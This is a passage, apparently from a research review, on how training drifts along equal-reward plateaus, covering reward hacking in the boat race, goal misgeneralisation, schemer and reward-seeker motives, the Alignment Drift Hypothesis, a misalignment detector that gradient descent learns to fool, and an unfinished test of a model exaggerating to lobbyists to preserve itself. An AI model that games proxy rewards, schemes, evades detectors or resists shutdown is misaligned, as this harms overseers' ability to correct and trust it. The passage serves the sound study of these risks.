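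A baseline is a number that training subtracts from each reward. If it equals the average reward, here 1, nothing is left to reinforce and the policy doesn't change. With a baseline of 0.9, each step is a tenth as long as it would be with no baseline, so drifting the same distance takes a hundred times as many steps. According to *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), low baselines make a policy commit to actions it has already tried, and high ones push it away from them. With the natural policy gradient, the choice of baseline can determine whether training finds the best action.

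An entropy bonus rewards the policy for choosing its actions more randomly. In this example, it adds −0.1 × β × z × p(1 − p) to each update, where β is the strength of the bonus. The plateau is then no longer flat, and the added term pushes p toward 50%, but a weak bonus hardly counteracts the noise.

| Training, with a step size of 0.1 | Share of time with one action above 90%, in the long run |
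|---|---|
| No baseline, no bonus | approaches 100% |
| No baseline, bonus of 0.01 | about 85% |
| No baseline, bonus of 0.1 | about 0.5% |
| Baseline equal to the reward, starting at 50% | 0% (the policy does not move) |

### Why one correct answer can crowd out another

With an exact baseline, the relative probabilities of two equally good answers stay the same only if there is nothing else to learn. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct answer earns 0.2 more than average. But the model gives the first answer more often, so that answer's logit (the number that sets its probability) rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 times the step size, compared with 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the second. If training follows these average updates exactly, the probabilities change as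 follows.

| Wrong answer | Leading correct answer | Other correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| 1.0% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.4% | 9.5% |

The leading answer extends its lead even without randomness, so this is not drift. It is not ordinary natural selection either, because selection would remove the unfit gene variant and leave the two equally fit ones at their ratio of 5 to 3.

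In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO with a model of this kind and find that the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually takes all the probability. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the path. Training on finite groups adds random fluctuations that resemble genetic drift and shrink with the square root of the group size. If two correct answers start with almost equal probability, these fluctuations can determine which one leads.

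Rad and colleagues also describe a case in which right and wrong answers are equally rewarded on average, because a faulty checker passes wrong answers as often as right ones. The average update is then zero, leaving only fluctuations. When they added artificial errors to the rewards of a model with three billion weights, its accuracy on programming tasks rose if the checker was better than chance and fell if it was worse, as the theory predicts.

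Dang, Baek and colleagues also conclude that GRPO collapses onto one of several equally good answers, in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They find that adding a KL penalty to a basic policy gradient stops the collapse and preserves the initial proportions of the good answers. The penalty cannot restore variety that the model lost before this training began.

Unlike a real network, these models give every answer its own adjustable probability, but experiments on language models show a similar loss. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models that settle on a few solutions to a problem and neglect other valid ones. The average reward can keep rising because it does not depend on how many different solutions the model uses. The loss instead lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

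Training a model to imitate worked examples can reduce the variety of its solutions, as reinforcement learning can. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from a model that was learning this way, and the solutions became less varied as training continued. The model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts also fell. Averaging its weights with those of an earlier version reversed almost all of that drop and improved its success rate on single attempts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, preserves more variety than a basic policy gradient.

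A loss of diversity can spread to questions on which no answer has earned any reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models under training gave fewer distinct answers than the original model to questions they had not yet solved. All the answers to such a question were wrong, so they all earned the same reward. According to the paper, training on solved questions made the model's answers less varied on all questions.

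How strong a bonus must be to keep a policy producing several answers depends on the reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the reward favours answers that agree with the model's other answers. In one version with ten possible answers, a pull toward equal probabilities always fails to preserve several answers below a strength of 0.1 and always succeeds above 0.28. Between those strengths, the outcome depends on the policy's initial probabilities.

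In Hwang and Hwang's calculations for GRPO, a bonus for rare answers has to be two to three times as strong if training adds it after dividing by the standard deviation instead of before. On a set of mathematics problems, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but lowered the success rate of single attempts.

### Reasoning that the reward does not check

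Many reasoning models write out their working before they answer, but the reward checks only the final answer, so different texts that lead to the same answer are equally rewarded. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under such a reward, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of human texts does not allow this, because the texts specify the reasoning. The theorem does not show how fast the language will change, or that it will change at all in a given run.

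### Slow movement toward flat solutions

Gradient noise can also push the weights in a consistent direction. In supervised learning, where training minimises an error called the loss, large networks usually have many weight settings with zero loss. Some lie in wide parts of a valley, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and others lie in narrow parts. Certain kinds of noise slowly move the weights along the valley floor toward the wider parts, even though the loss is zero all along it.

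One example is a model with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by uv. It is trained only to output 1 for an input of 1, so every pair with uv = 1 has zero loss. These pairs form the floor of a valley in the loss. The curvature across the floor is u² + v², which is 4.25 at u = 2 and v = 0.5 but only 2 at u = v = 1.

Now add label noise by changing the target at random to 0.9 or 1.1 at each step. If the model's output misses the target by e and the step size is η, gradient descent subtracts ηev from u and ηeu from v. Multiplying out gives

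new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²e²).

The gap between u² and v² therefore shrinks whether the output is too high or too low. With η = 0.1, the gap halves roughly every 6,000 steps, and the weights approach u = v, the flattest point. If the label were correct, e would be zero everywhere on the floor and the weights would not change.

The change in this example barely affects the output, since the model always multiplies its input by about 1. In a larger network, such a change can alter the outputs for untested inputs. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, trained small networks to draw a curve through a set of points. Without label noise, training stopped at a curve about 5.2 long. With label noise, the network first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, moved to a smoother curve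 about 4.3 long. The curve between the points shows the network's outputs for inputs outside the training set, and it changed while the training error stayed near zero.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended the theory to realistic step sizes in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. The pull toward flatness grows with the step size and the noise, and weakens as each update averages over more examples. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few correctly labelled examples at a time, stays at any solution that fits every example exactly, because the error is zero whichever examples it uses. Blanc and colleagues suggest that data a model cannot fit perfectly might have an effect similar to label noise.

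Li, Wang and Arora (2021) show in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that this movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the step size, so halving η means about four times as many steps. They also analyse noise that is equally strong in every direction, which is the case closest to random mutation. With this noise, the weights take a random walk along the valley floor, with an added pull toward flatter regions.

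This pull resembles the way large evolving populations gather at genotypes that tolerate mutations. In evolution the bias comes from competition, but a single model under noisy gradient training can move toward flatness without competitors. The noise repeatedly pushes the model up the valley's sides, and the slopes there return it to a slightly wider part of the floor.

### Policy churn

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much behaviour changes from one update to the next in programs that learn to play Atari video games. These programs estimate the value of each action and usually choose the highest-valued one. A single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of all game situations. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000.

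Late in training, after the score had levelled off, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations, including in the game Pong, where play was arguably already perfect. Over ten million updates, a program changes its preferred action about a million times in each situation. Schaul and colleagues explain that many of these changes don't affect the score, because some actions have no effect at that moment and different sequences of actions can lead to the same result.

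They tested several explanations. Most swaps were not between actions known to be equivalent, and churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear one, and it was lower when the values of the best and second-best actions were further apart. They conclude that churn needs both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every situation. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) focuses on situations outside the batch used for an update. It describes how unintended changes in estimated values and the policy feed into each other, and proposes ways to reduce these changes.

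Churn is weaker evidence of drift than it may appear from these numbers. If two actions have nearly equal estimated values, tiny changes in those estimates can reverse their ranking thousands of times without moving the policy far from where it started. As with the evolved robots, measuring drift would require comparing policies many updates apart. The programs also always switched fully to the action with the highest estimate, whereas a language model's probabilities can shift gradually. The programs often learned well without deliberate random actions, because churn led them to try enough different actions.

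### Deriving gradient descent from evolution

Evolution and gradient descent are closely related mathematically. Selection shifts a population's average value for a trait in proportion to the trait's variance and the slope of fitness with respect to that trait, so the variance acts as a step size. In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) uses this to derive SGD and several more advanced methods from the evolution of an asexual population. The derivation covers Adam, a widely used optimiser, only if its momentum term is changed.

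Grimmer also reviews earlier work linking gradient descent to evolution. In 2021, Whitelam and colleagues showed that randomly mutating a network's weights approximates gradient descent with added noise, if the search always accepts improvements and sometimes accepts changes for the worse. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues connected SGD with a standard model from population genetics, and compared flat solutions with how populations at high mutation rates tend to favour robustness over peak fitness.

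Grimmer's derivation divides the population into lineages and follows one of them. For the result to be a faithful simulation of evolution, each step needs a particular amount of random noise:

noise variance = mutation variance − change in the lineage's variance.

If the lineage's variance stays constant, the noise is as large as mutation and equally strong in every direction. On a plateau the slope is zero and only this noise remains, so the lineage drifts. Ordinary SGD lacks this noise because its own comes from differences between the gradients of training examples, which disappear at a perfect fit.

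## Trained policies that earn the same reward and behave differently

Even if training never moves a policy along a plateau, separate training runs can end at different points on it. The range of behaviour across those runs depends on which policies share the top score.

### Seventy shortest paths

A robot starts in the top-left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner. It earns the full reward only if it gets there in eight moves, the fewest possible. Four of these must go right and four down, in any order, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 shortest paths. A deterministic policy lists one move (up, down, left or right) for each of the 24 cells other than the goal. A shortest path fixes the move in eight of those cells. The robot never enters the other 16, so the moves listed for them can be anything without changing the reward.

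This gives 70 × 4¹⁶ top-scoring policies, about 3 × 10¹¹, or roughly 0.1% of all 4²⁴ policies. They differ visibly in which of the 70 paths they take, and each path comes with 4¹⁶ (more than four billion) combinations of hidden responses.

If a mutation changes the move in one cell, a top-scoring policy has 72 possible mutations. At least 48 of them are neutral, because each of the 16 unvisited cells has three other moves. All the top-scoring policies belong to one neutral network. Suppose the robot moves right from one cell and then down from the next. A hidden mutation can set the unvisited cell below the first cell to "right", and a visible mutation can then change the first cell's move to "down", which sends the robot through the cell below. Repeating this at other bends turns any shortest path into any other.

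The hidden moves matter when the robot starts somewhere else. A policy reaches the goal from every cell only if its moves form a tree leading to the goal, and a 5-by-5 grid has 557,568,000 such trees. Even if all of them contained a shortest path from the original corner, they would make up less than 0.2% of the top-scoring policies, so a single drifting lineage would spend less than 0.2% of its time at policies that reach the goal from every cell.

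If the evaluator instead tests every starting cell and rewards only shortest paths, 16 cells have two good moves and the eight in the goal's row and column have one, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. These policies still take different routes, but all reach the goal from any cell.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Researchers can't list every top-scoring version of a large neural network, but they can train the same network many times and compare the results. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then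 tested the copies on distorted photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.11 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

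Accuracy on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much as ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on ObjectNet varied only twice as much. A copy's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted its accuracy on the distorted images. The accuracy of a larger classifier trained on much more data still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

The copies also differed on ordinary images, even though their scores there were almost the same. Two copies gave different answers to 16% of these images on average, and to 51% of the ObjectNet images.

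D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which shows up as variation between copies of a model, from failures that the training data make unavoidable. If doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, a classifier needs to use the ink to get the best score on those images, so every well-trained copy should fail in the same way when the ink is absent. As with the separately evolved Markov Brains, variation between copies is not evidence of drift.

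### Running past the coin

Training can also produce the same unintended policy every time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

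They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, an agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward in the new environment is low and that its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an arbitrary policy. An agent that merely got stuck would meet only the first condition.

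"Go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward in the training levels. The agents consistently preferred going to the end across random seeds, so chance does not explain the preference. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour unintended goals that are simpler or that give more frequent feedback, as with the bias toward simple functions described earlier. In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, though the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

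In CoinRun, agents were much more likely to go for the coin when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 10 points in those levels, which lowers its average reward by at most 0.2 points per level. The two goals therefore no longer earned exactly the same reward, and training could act on the small difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also went for coins in the rest of it.

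*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this in general terms. A level is distinguishing if it separates the true goal from a proxy. α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in use. The main concern is the case where α is close to zero and β is close to one. In the original CoinRun experiment α was zero, and placing coins at random raised it to at most 2%.

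*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how far an agent's training, including the sequence of its training stages, predicts which of the possible behaviours it will show in unfamiliar environments. It compares agents from over 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

Policies can also have identical observable behaviour in a task but different internal representations. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes such policies, which learned by imitating the same expert. Groups of these policies could do better under changed conditions than single ones. A group can outperform a member only if some members respond differently, so some of the internal differences affected behaviour when conditions changed.

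### A race in which laps and loops pay the same

In CoinRun, the unintended behaviour appears only after the environment changes, but a proxy reward can also give two very different behaviours the same reward during training. One example is the boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A boat moves around a square track of eight cells, with an arrow tile in the middle of each side. It gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point per step. The designer wants it to complete laps, so a hidden score counts its clockwise moves minus its anticlockwise ones.

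A boat that does laps alternately enters arrow tiles and corners, earning +2 and −1 in turn. A boat that repeatedly enters one arrow tile and backs out earns the same rewards in the same order. In 100 steps, both earn a proxy reward of 50, but the hidden score is 100 for the first boat and 0 for the second. Giving less weight to later rewards cannot make their totals differ, because their rewards match at every step.

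If a policy is a table with one of four moves for each cell, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 policies. When the boat starts in a corner, 4,370 of them earn the highest proxy reward.

| Behaviour | Cells visited | Top-scoring policies |
|---|---|---|
| Full laps | 8 | 1 |
| Back and forth at the first arrow tile | 2 | 4,096 |
| Back and forth at the second | 4 | 256 |
| Back and forth at the third | 6 | 16 |
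| Back and forth at the fourth | 8 | 1 |

Reversing the lap policy's move on any one arrow tile produces a loop without changing the reward. Four of the policy's 24 possible mutations do this, so a lineage that tries one random mutation per generation stops doing laps after six generations on average. It can return to laps from any loop if mutations set the moves on unvisited cells to "clockwise" and then reverse the move on the arrow tile. In the long run, though, it does laps in only one generation out of 4,370. With this genotype, drift alone leads to behaviour that the designer does not want, while the reward stays constant.

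Gradient training on the proxy reward also produces the loop. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, and with both methods the agents learned to go back and forth instead of completing the race. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the boat race into text for language models, with 50 steps per race. By the original rules, the highest proxy reward either behaviour can then earn is 25.

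| Model | Proxy reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no training on the race | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights, after GRPO on the proxy reward | about 22 | near 0 |

The first model completed laps, and the others looped at a single tile. The smaller models had scored poorly on both measures before training, so they did not start out completing laps and then drift away from that behaviour.

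Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to a lack of exploration, because the models discover it immediately and never try a full lap. An entropy bonus of 0.01 did not change the outcome, and a bonus of 0.1 made the output incoherent. But even if the models had tried full laps, GRPO would not have shifted them away from the loop, because laps earn no more proxy reward. The loop is also easier to learn, since it requires correct moves in only two cells rather than all eight.

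This kind of reward hacking, or earning a high proxy reward in an unintended way, differs from cases where the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. Another of the gridworlds has a shortcut that carries a 30-point penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, agents earn more by taking the shortcut than by going the long way round, so ordinary selection for reward explains why they learn to take it.

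### Moving a trained network along its plateau

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a way to explore the plateau around one trained network, which they call the anchor. Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC) alternates between moving the weights in flat directions and correcting the resulting errors. It measures those errors with the loss

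L(θ) = ½ × average of |f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)|²,

where f_θ₀(x) is the anchor's output for input x and f_θ(x) is the output of the network with new weights θ. The average covers a fixed set of inputs.

1. Find the flat directions from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction.
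2. Take a small step in a direction with almost no curvature.
3. Take a few gradient steps that reduce L, to bring the outputs back toward the anchor's.
4. Repeat, and find the flat directions again when the error grows too large.

The earlier two-weight model, which multiplies its input by uv, shows why the correction is needed. At u = v = 1, the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. A step to u = 1.1 and v = 0.9 reduces the product from 1 to 0.99. The correction moves the weights to about 1.104 and 0.905, which brings the product back to 1, and the next step starts from there.

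The size of the plateau depends on how much curvature still counts as flat. In small networks with 4,611 weights, Huang and colleagues found that about 96% of the directions counted as flat when the cutoff was a thousandth of the largest curvature, and 37% when it was a ten-millionth.

HNC can also steer toward a chosen property. It calculates which change in the weights would increase that property fastest, then multiplies the part of that change along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature along that eigenvector and μ is the cutoff. This keeps about 99% of the part when the curvature is a hundredth of the cutoff, and about 1% when it is a hundred times the cutoff.

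For policies, HNC aims to change the actions but keep the reward, so it preserves an estimate of the reward instead of the outputs. It records the policy's actions and how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. It estimates a new policy's reward by giving more weight to the actions the new policy would take more often. Steering increases the KL divergence between the old and new policies' actions, or a similar measure when actions are continuous. HNC makes new recordings every few steps because a changed policy encounters different situations.

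### What steering found

In one experiment, a simulated fly had to follow an odour plume upwind to its source. The anchor surged upwind when it detected the odour and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. HNC found a policy with a comparable return (the total reward in an episode) that moved to the edge of the plume and followed it smoothly, with fewer sweeps.

Huang and colleagues then compared the policies in conditions absent from training. The anchor failed every trial with a sparse plume or noisy wind, while the new policy succeeded in some of them. When the wind changed direction partway through, the new policy reached the source more than twice as often as the anchor. These results show that unrewarded differences can be improvements, although the search started from only one anchor. The return also rose early in the search, so HNC may have improved the policy in general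 as well as moving it along a plateau.

In the boat race, Huang and colleagues first trained ten small networks on the hidden score, because networks trained on the proxy reward find the loop on their own. All ten learned to do laps. HNC then altered each network over 120 steps, pushing it toward different actions while preserving its proxy reward. The three policies that changed most stopped making progress and collected their reward from a single tile.

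A policy can change continuously from laps to the loop while its proxy reward stays constant. Suppose a boat always moves clockwise from a corner. From an arrow tile, it moves clockwise with probability q and otherwise backs out. Either way, it reaches a corner and next moves onto an arrow tile, so its proxy reward is the same for every q. Its average hidden score over 100 steps is 100q, which falls from 100 for laps (q = 1) to 0 for the loop (q = 0).

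A third experiment used a simulated four-legged robot rewarded mainly for forward speed. HNC changed the timing of the robot's leg movements while the average return stayed the same. The anchor policy stood almost still in 5 of 30 trials. The new policy got stuck less often, but sometimes reared up so far that the trial ended early. How well one policy did from a given starting position did not predict how well the other did from the same position.

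For comparison, Huang and colleagues changed the weights of the robot's policy in random directions until its actions had changed as much as under HNC. These changes reduced the return by more than half. Policies with equal reward and different behaviour therefore exist close to the anchor, but random changes of that size usually do not produce them.

### Walks without steering

These searches show that policies with unintended behaviour can lie near a trained policy and earn the same reward. They give little evidence of how often ordinary training reaches such policies, because HNC was designed to find different behaviour. Even so, only three of the ten boat-race policies ended in the loop. All the searches on policies were steered, and the random changes to the robot's weights can't replace an unsteered search because they weren't restricted to the plateau of equal reward.

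Huang and colleagues ran HNC without steering on small networks trained for a memory task. Each network receives positive or negative pulses on three channels and has to continuously output the sign of the latest pulse on each. This gives eight combinations to remember, and the anchor stores each as a separate stable state of its internal activity. After an unsteered walk of 600 steps, those stable states had disappeared. The internal activity now kept moving within eight separate regions, while the outputs stayed steady and at least 99% accurate under the usual conditions.

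Responses to untested inputs had changed too. As the pulses were weakened below their training strength, the network from this walk began to make mistakes before the anchor did. When the pulses were stronger than in training, it made mistakes while the anchor and two steered networks stayed accurate. Movement along a plateau can change responses to untested inputs even when nothing steers the network toward a change. The harm was lower accuracy, as in the language models trained with ES, and the network did not acquire a new goal.

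By one measure of internal similarity, the unsteered walks ended about as far from their anchors as separately trained networks are from one another. The steered walks ended much further away, even though they changed the weights less. The steered policies are therefore a poor guide to what an unsteered walk would typically find.

Even the unsteered walks were more directed than drift. Each started in a random direction and kept to it as closely as the flat directions allowed. If all steps have the same length, 600 steps in a straight line cover as much distance as a random walk typically covers in 360,000 steps (600²). Gradient training, as described earlier, may hardly move in flat directions.

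Large internal changes can also leave behaviour mostly intact. Huang and colleagues steered an image classifier with 22 million weights toward different internal representations while preserving its outputs on 512 photographs. The weights changed by only 1.3%, yet the representations became less similar to the original's than an untrained network's are. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. On images not used in this process, the new network agreed with the original at least about as often as copies retrained through the last stage with a different seed.

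Researchers could test unguided training directly by continuing to train the ten lap-following boats on the proxy reward, without steering, and recording how often they move clockwise from an arrow tile. Moving on and backing out earn the same reward there. If the boats gradually stopped doing laps while the proxy reward stayed the same, ordinary training would have moved them along the plateau to the loop.

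## Whether equally rewarded motives can drift

A boat that completes laps behaves visibly differently from one that loops at a single tile. But two policies could also act identically throughout training and differ only in their motives. A coding assistant that wants to write correct programs and one that wants high scores will write the same programs as long as only correct programs score well. Some researchers argue that an AI's motives could change during training while its reward and its behaviour in training stay the same.

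### Motives that lead to the same reward

Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treats motives as something that training selects. A motive is a tendency to choose actions that the AI expects to bring about some result. It gains influence when the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it. The definition is broad enough to include "a closing bracket should follow an opening bracket", and it does not depend on a network storing its motives in any particular place.

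Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes, plus a score from a second network that judges the program. Suppose one of a task's ten tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that cares only about correct code passes the other nine. Three families of motives lead an agent to pass all ten.

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that directly causes selection. One that seeks reward passes the faulty test because doing so raises its reward.
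- *Schemers* want something that they can bring about later if training selects them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run passes the faulty test because training might otherwise change it before it can make any.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives. One part of the mixture might favour passing whatever tests are present, and another might favour pleasing the second network, with no further aim behind either.

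All three motives earn the same reward, so selection does not favour any of them over the others. Selection does work against the intended motive, which passes only nine tests, but this is ordinary selection caused by a flawed reward. If all ten tests were sound, the intended motive would earn the same reward as the others.

The families differ in situations that training did not include, such as one where developers truthfully offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful.

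| Motive | Response to the offer | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward | accepts | keeps doing what earns reward |
| Seeks influence over the AI's later actions | declines, to avoid correction | keeps doing what preserves its influence |
| Schemes for a long-term goal | probably declines, to avoid correction | tries to gain power |
| Kludge | depends on its parts | depends on its parts, and may resemble training |

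A difference in motive is thus a difference in latent phenotypes, like that between two robots that score the same in the light but behave differently in the dark. Adding the offer to the evaluation would reveal an agent that seeks reward, but would not distinguish a schemer from an agent that seeks influence.

The rewards may also be only approximately equal. A schemer can lose reward by mistaking a test for a real opportunity to act on its goal, or by spending effort working out whether anyone is watching. Selection could remove schemers if these losses are large enough to affect training.

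### What decides when reward does not

The starting point influences which behaviour training strengthens. A language model has learned to imitate human text before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. Mallen thinks many current models finish training without some forms of reward hacking that would have earned more reward, because they never came across them. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained language models in settings where two dispositions earned identical reward. Training amplified the disposition that was already present at the start.

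Simplicity may favour a single general motive. A desire for reward applies to every task, whereas a kludge of narrow motives needs a suitable one for each kind of task. When a new kind of task appears, a general motive can already guide behaviour, so training strengthens it. This advantage shrinks if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because a few narrow motives are then enough.

Training may favour kludges because they take less computation. A habit can produce the right action immediately, while a schemer first has to work out that pleasing its trainers will eventually lead to more paperclips. For the same reason, training may produce a reward-seeker more easily than a schemer.

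Chance events early in training can also affect what an agent learns later. If training penalises an agent a few times for a crude hack, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Two runs with different early events could therefore end with different motives. As with separately trained image classifiers, such a difference would not be evidence of drift.

The model is least useful for an AI that can reason about its own aims or that shares a memory with other copies. Such an AI might revise its motives after reflection, or adopt new ones from notes that other copies wrote, even if reward during training favoured neither change.

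### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

These influences affect which motives training first produces. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, ask whether an AI that starts with the intended motives would keep them. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that if developers' tests for alignment are fixed and unreliable, an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even when the developers keep selecting for alignment.

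They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot in a cold room. Heat can be spread through the room in far more ways than it can be concentrated in the pot, so random molecular motion cools the pot. Alignment is also a very specific state, so random changes to an AI's weights or memory should tend to destroy it. A burner can keep the pot warm only until the gas runs out, and selection for alignment may run out too. For example, training against a fixed reward model eventually produces text that exploits the model's flaws, such as text full of words like "wedding" that the model scores highly, so researchers limit the number of training steps.

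The first half of this analogy fits the light-sensing robot, whose good responses to untested inputs became random. The second half does not fit, because a test for alignment can become less reliable if training can improve the result without improving the alignment. A trial in the dark protects the robot's darkness entry for as long as the evaluator runs it, since the robot can pass only by staying put.

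### A population of 10,000 agents

Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has a drift probability (its chance of becoming misaligned at each step) and is either detectable or undetectable. At each step, the simulation removes the detectable misaligned agents and replaces them with aligned agents whose drift probability and detectability come from values present in the current population.

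Alignment fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps reduced it by about the same amount. The decline slows because the agents that drift quickly drift first, and removal eliminates the detectable ones. Most agents still aligned after 100 steps are those that take longer than that to drift.

This can be slow. If a fraction 0.1/t of the aligned agents becomes permanently misaligned at step t, the population loses about 7% of its remaining aligned agents between steps 10 and 20, and again between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The number of aligned agents halves only when the step count has grown about a thousandfold.

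How fast alignment actually declines depends heavily on the starting population. If many agents have drift probabilities close to zero, they soon dominate and the decline is slow. If such agents are rare, much more undetectable misalignment builds up before the decline slows.

However, hidden misalignment can only accumulate under the simulation's rules, because an undetectable agent that becomes misaligned never becomes aligned again and is never removed. In the boat race, by contrast, neutral mutations went both ways. The simulation can therefore suggest how fast hidden misalignment might build up if change goes only one way, but it provides no evidence for that assumption.

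Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, describes another population model, in which each AI holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value to the world, and selection acts only on the score. The model is neutral in Kimura's sense because a belief's true value has no direct effect on whether it spreads. A belief is deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If the correlation between score and value is ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

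1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With no correlation, 25% of beliefs are deceptive. Selection on a fixed test raised this share to about 35%, because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept harmful ones that scored well. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive. With a correlation of 0.8, about 10% are still deceptive before selection, and which of these took over varied between runs. Deception fell significantly without lowering test scores only when Eicher combined mutation with changing tests and evaluators that improved over time. These results concern selection on an imperfect test more than drift, and a "belief" in this model is only a pair of numbers.

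### A detector that training can fool

Clymer and colleagues' second model uses gradient descent on four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and variance of a misalignment detector. The bias is the amount by which the detector overstates alignment. Training tries to increase capability plus the detector's reading, which is

min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise),

where the noise is a random factor around 1 whose spread depends on the variance. Training also occasionally pushes alignment down slightly, to represent batches of data that happen to nudge a model toward other tendencies.

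A calculation without noise shows how training can restore the detector's reading without fully restoring alignment. Alignment starts at 1 and bias at 0. A nudge lowers alignment to 0.98, and the reading falls to 0.98 with it. Alignment and bias affect the reading equally, so gradient descent raises both by 0.01. The reading returns to 1, but alignment is only 0.99. Half of every nudge becomes permanent, so after 50 such nudges alignment has fallen to 0.5 and the detector still reads 1.

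Noise can also corrupt the detector when there are no nudges. If noise sometimes triggers the detector in a perfectly aligned model, training raises the bias to prevent these false alarms, so more misalignment can later go undetected.

Without noise, all combinations of alignment and bias that add up to 1 form a plateau. The model moves along it in one direction because every nudge lowers alignment, so the movement is weak selection rather than drift. If nudges raised alignment as often as they lowered it, alignment would wander instead of falling steadily.

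The plateau also disappears if fooling the detector lowers the model's reward. A lie detector might rely on parts of the network that are useful for other tasks, so corrupting it would make the model less capable. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a large enough penalty keeps the model aligned.

### Tests on language models

Clymer and colleagues also tested the first half of their hypothesis, that AI systems drift when nothing selects for alignment. They trained Llama-3-70B-instruct, a model that rarely broke the law to gain power, on ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave it emails in which it had to choose between following the law and preserving itself. In one, lobbyists opposing a law requiring off-switches for AI ask for technical arguments, and the model can either give an honest assessment or exaggerate the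 difficulties to protect itself.

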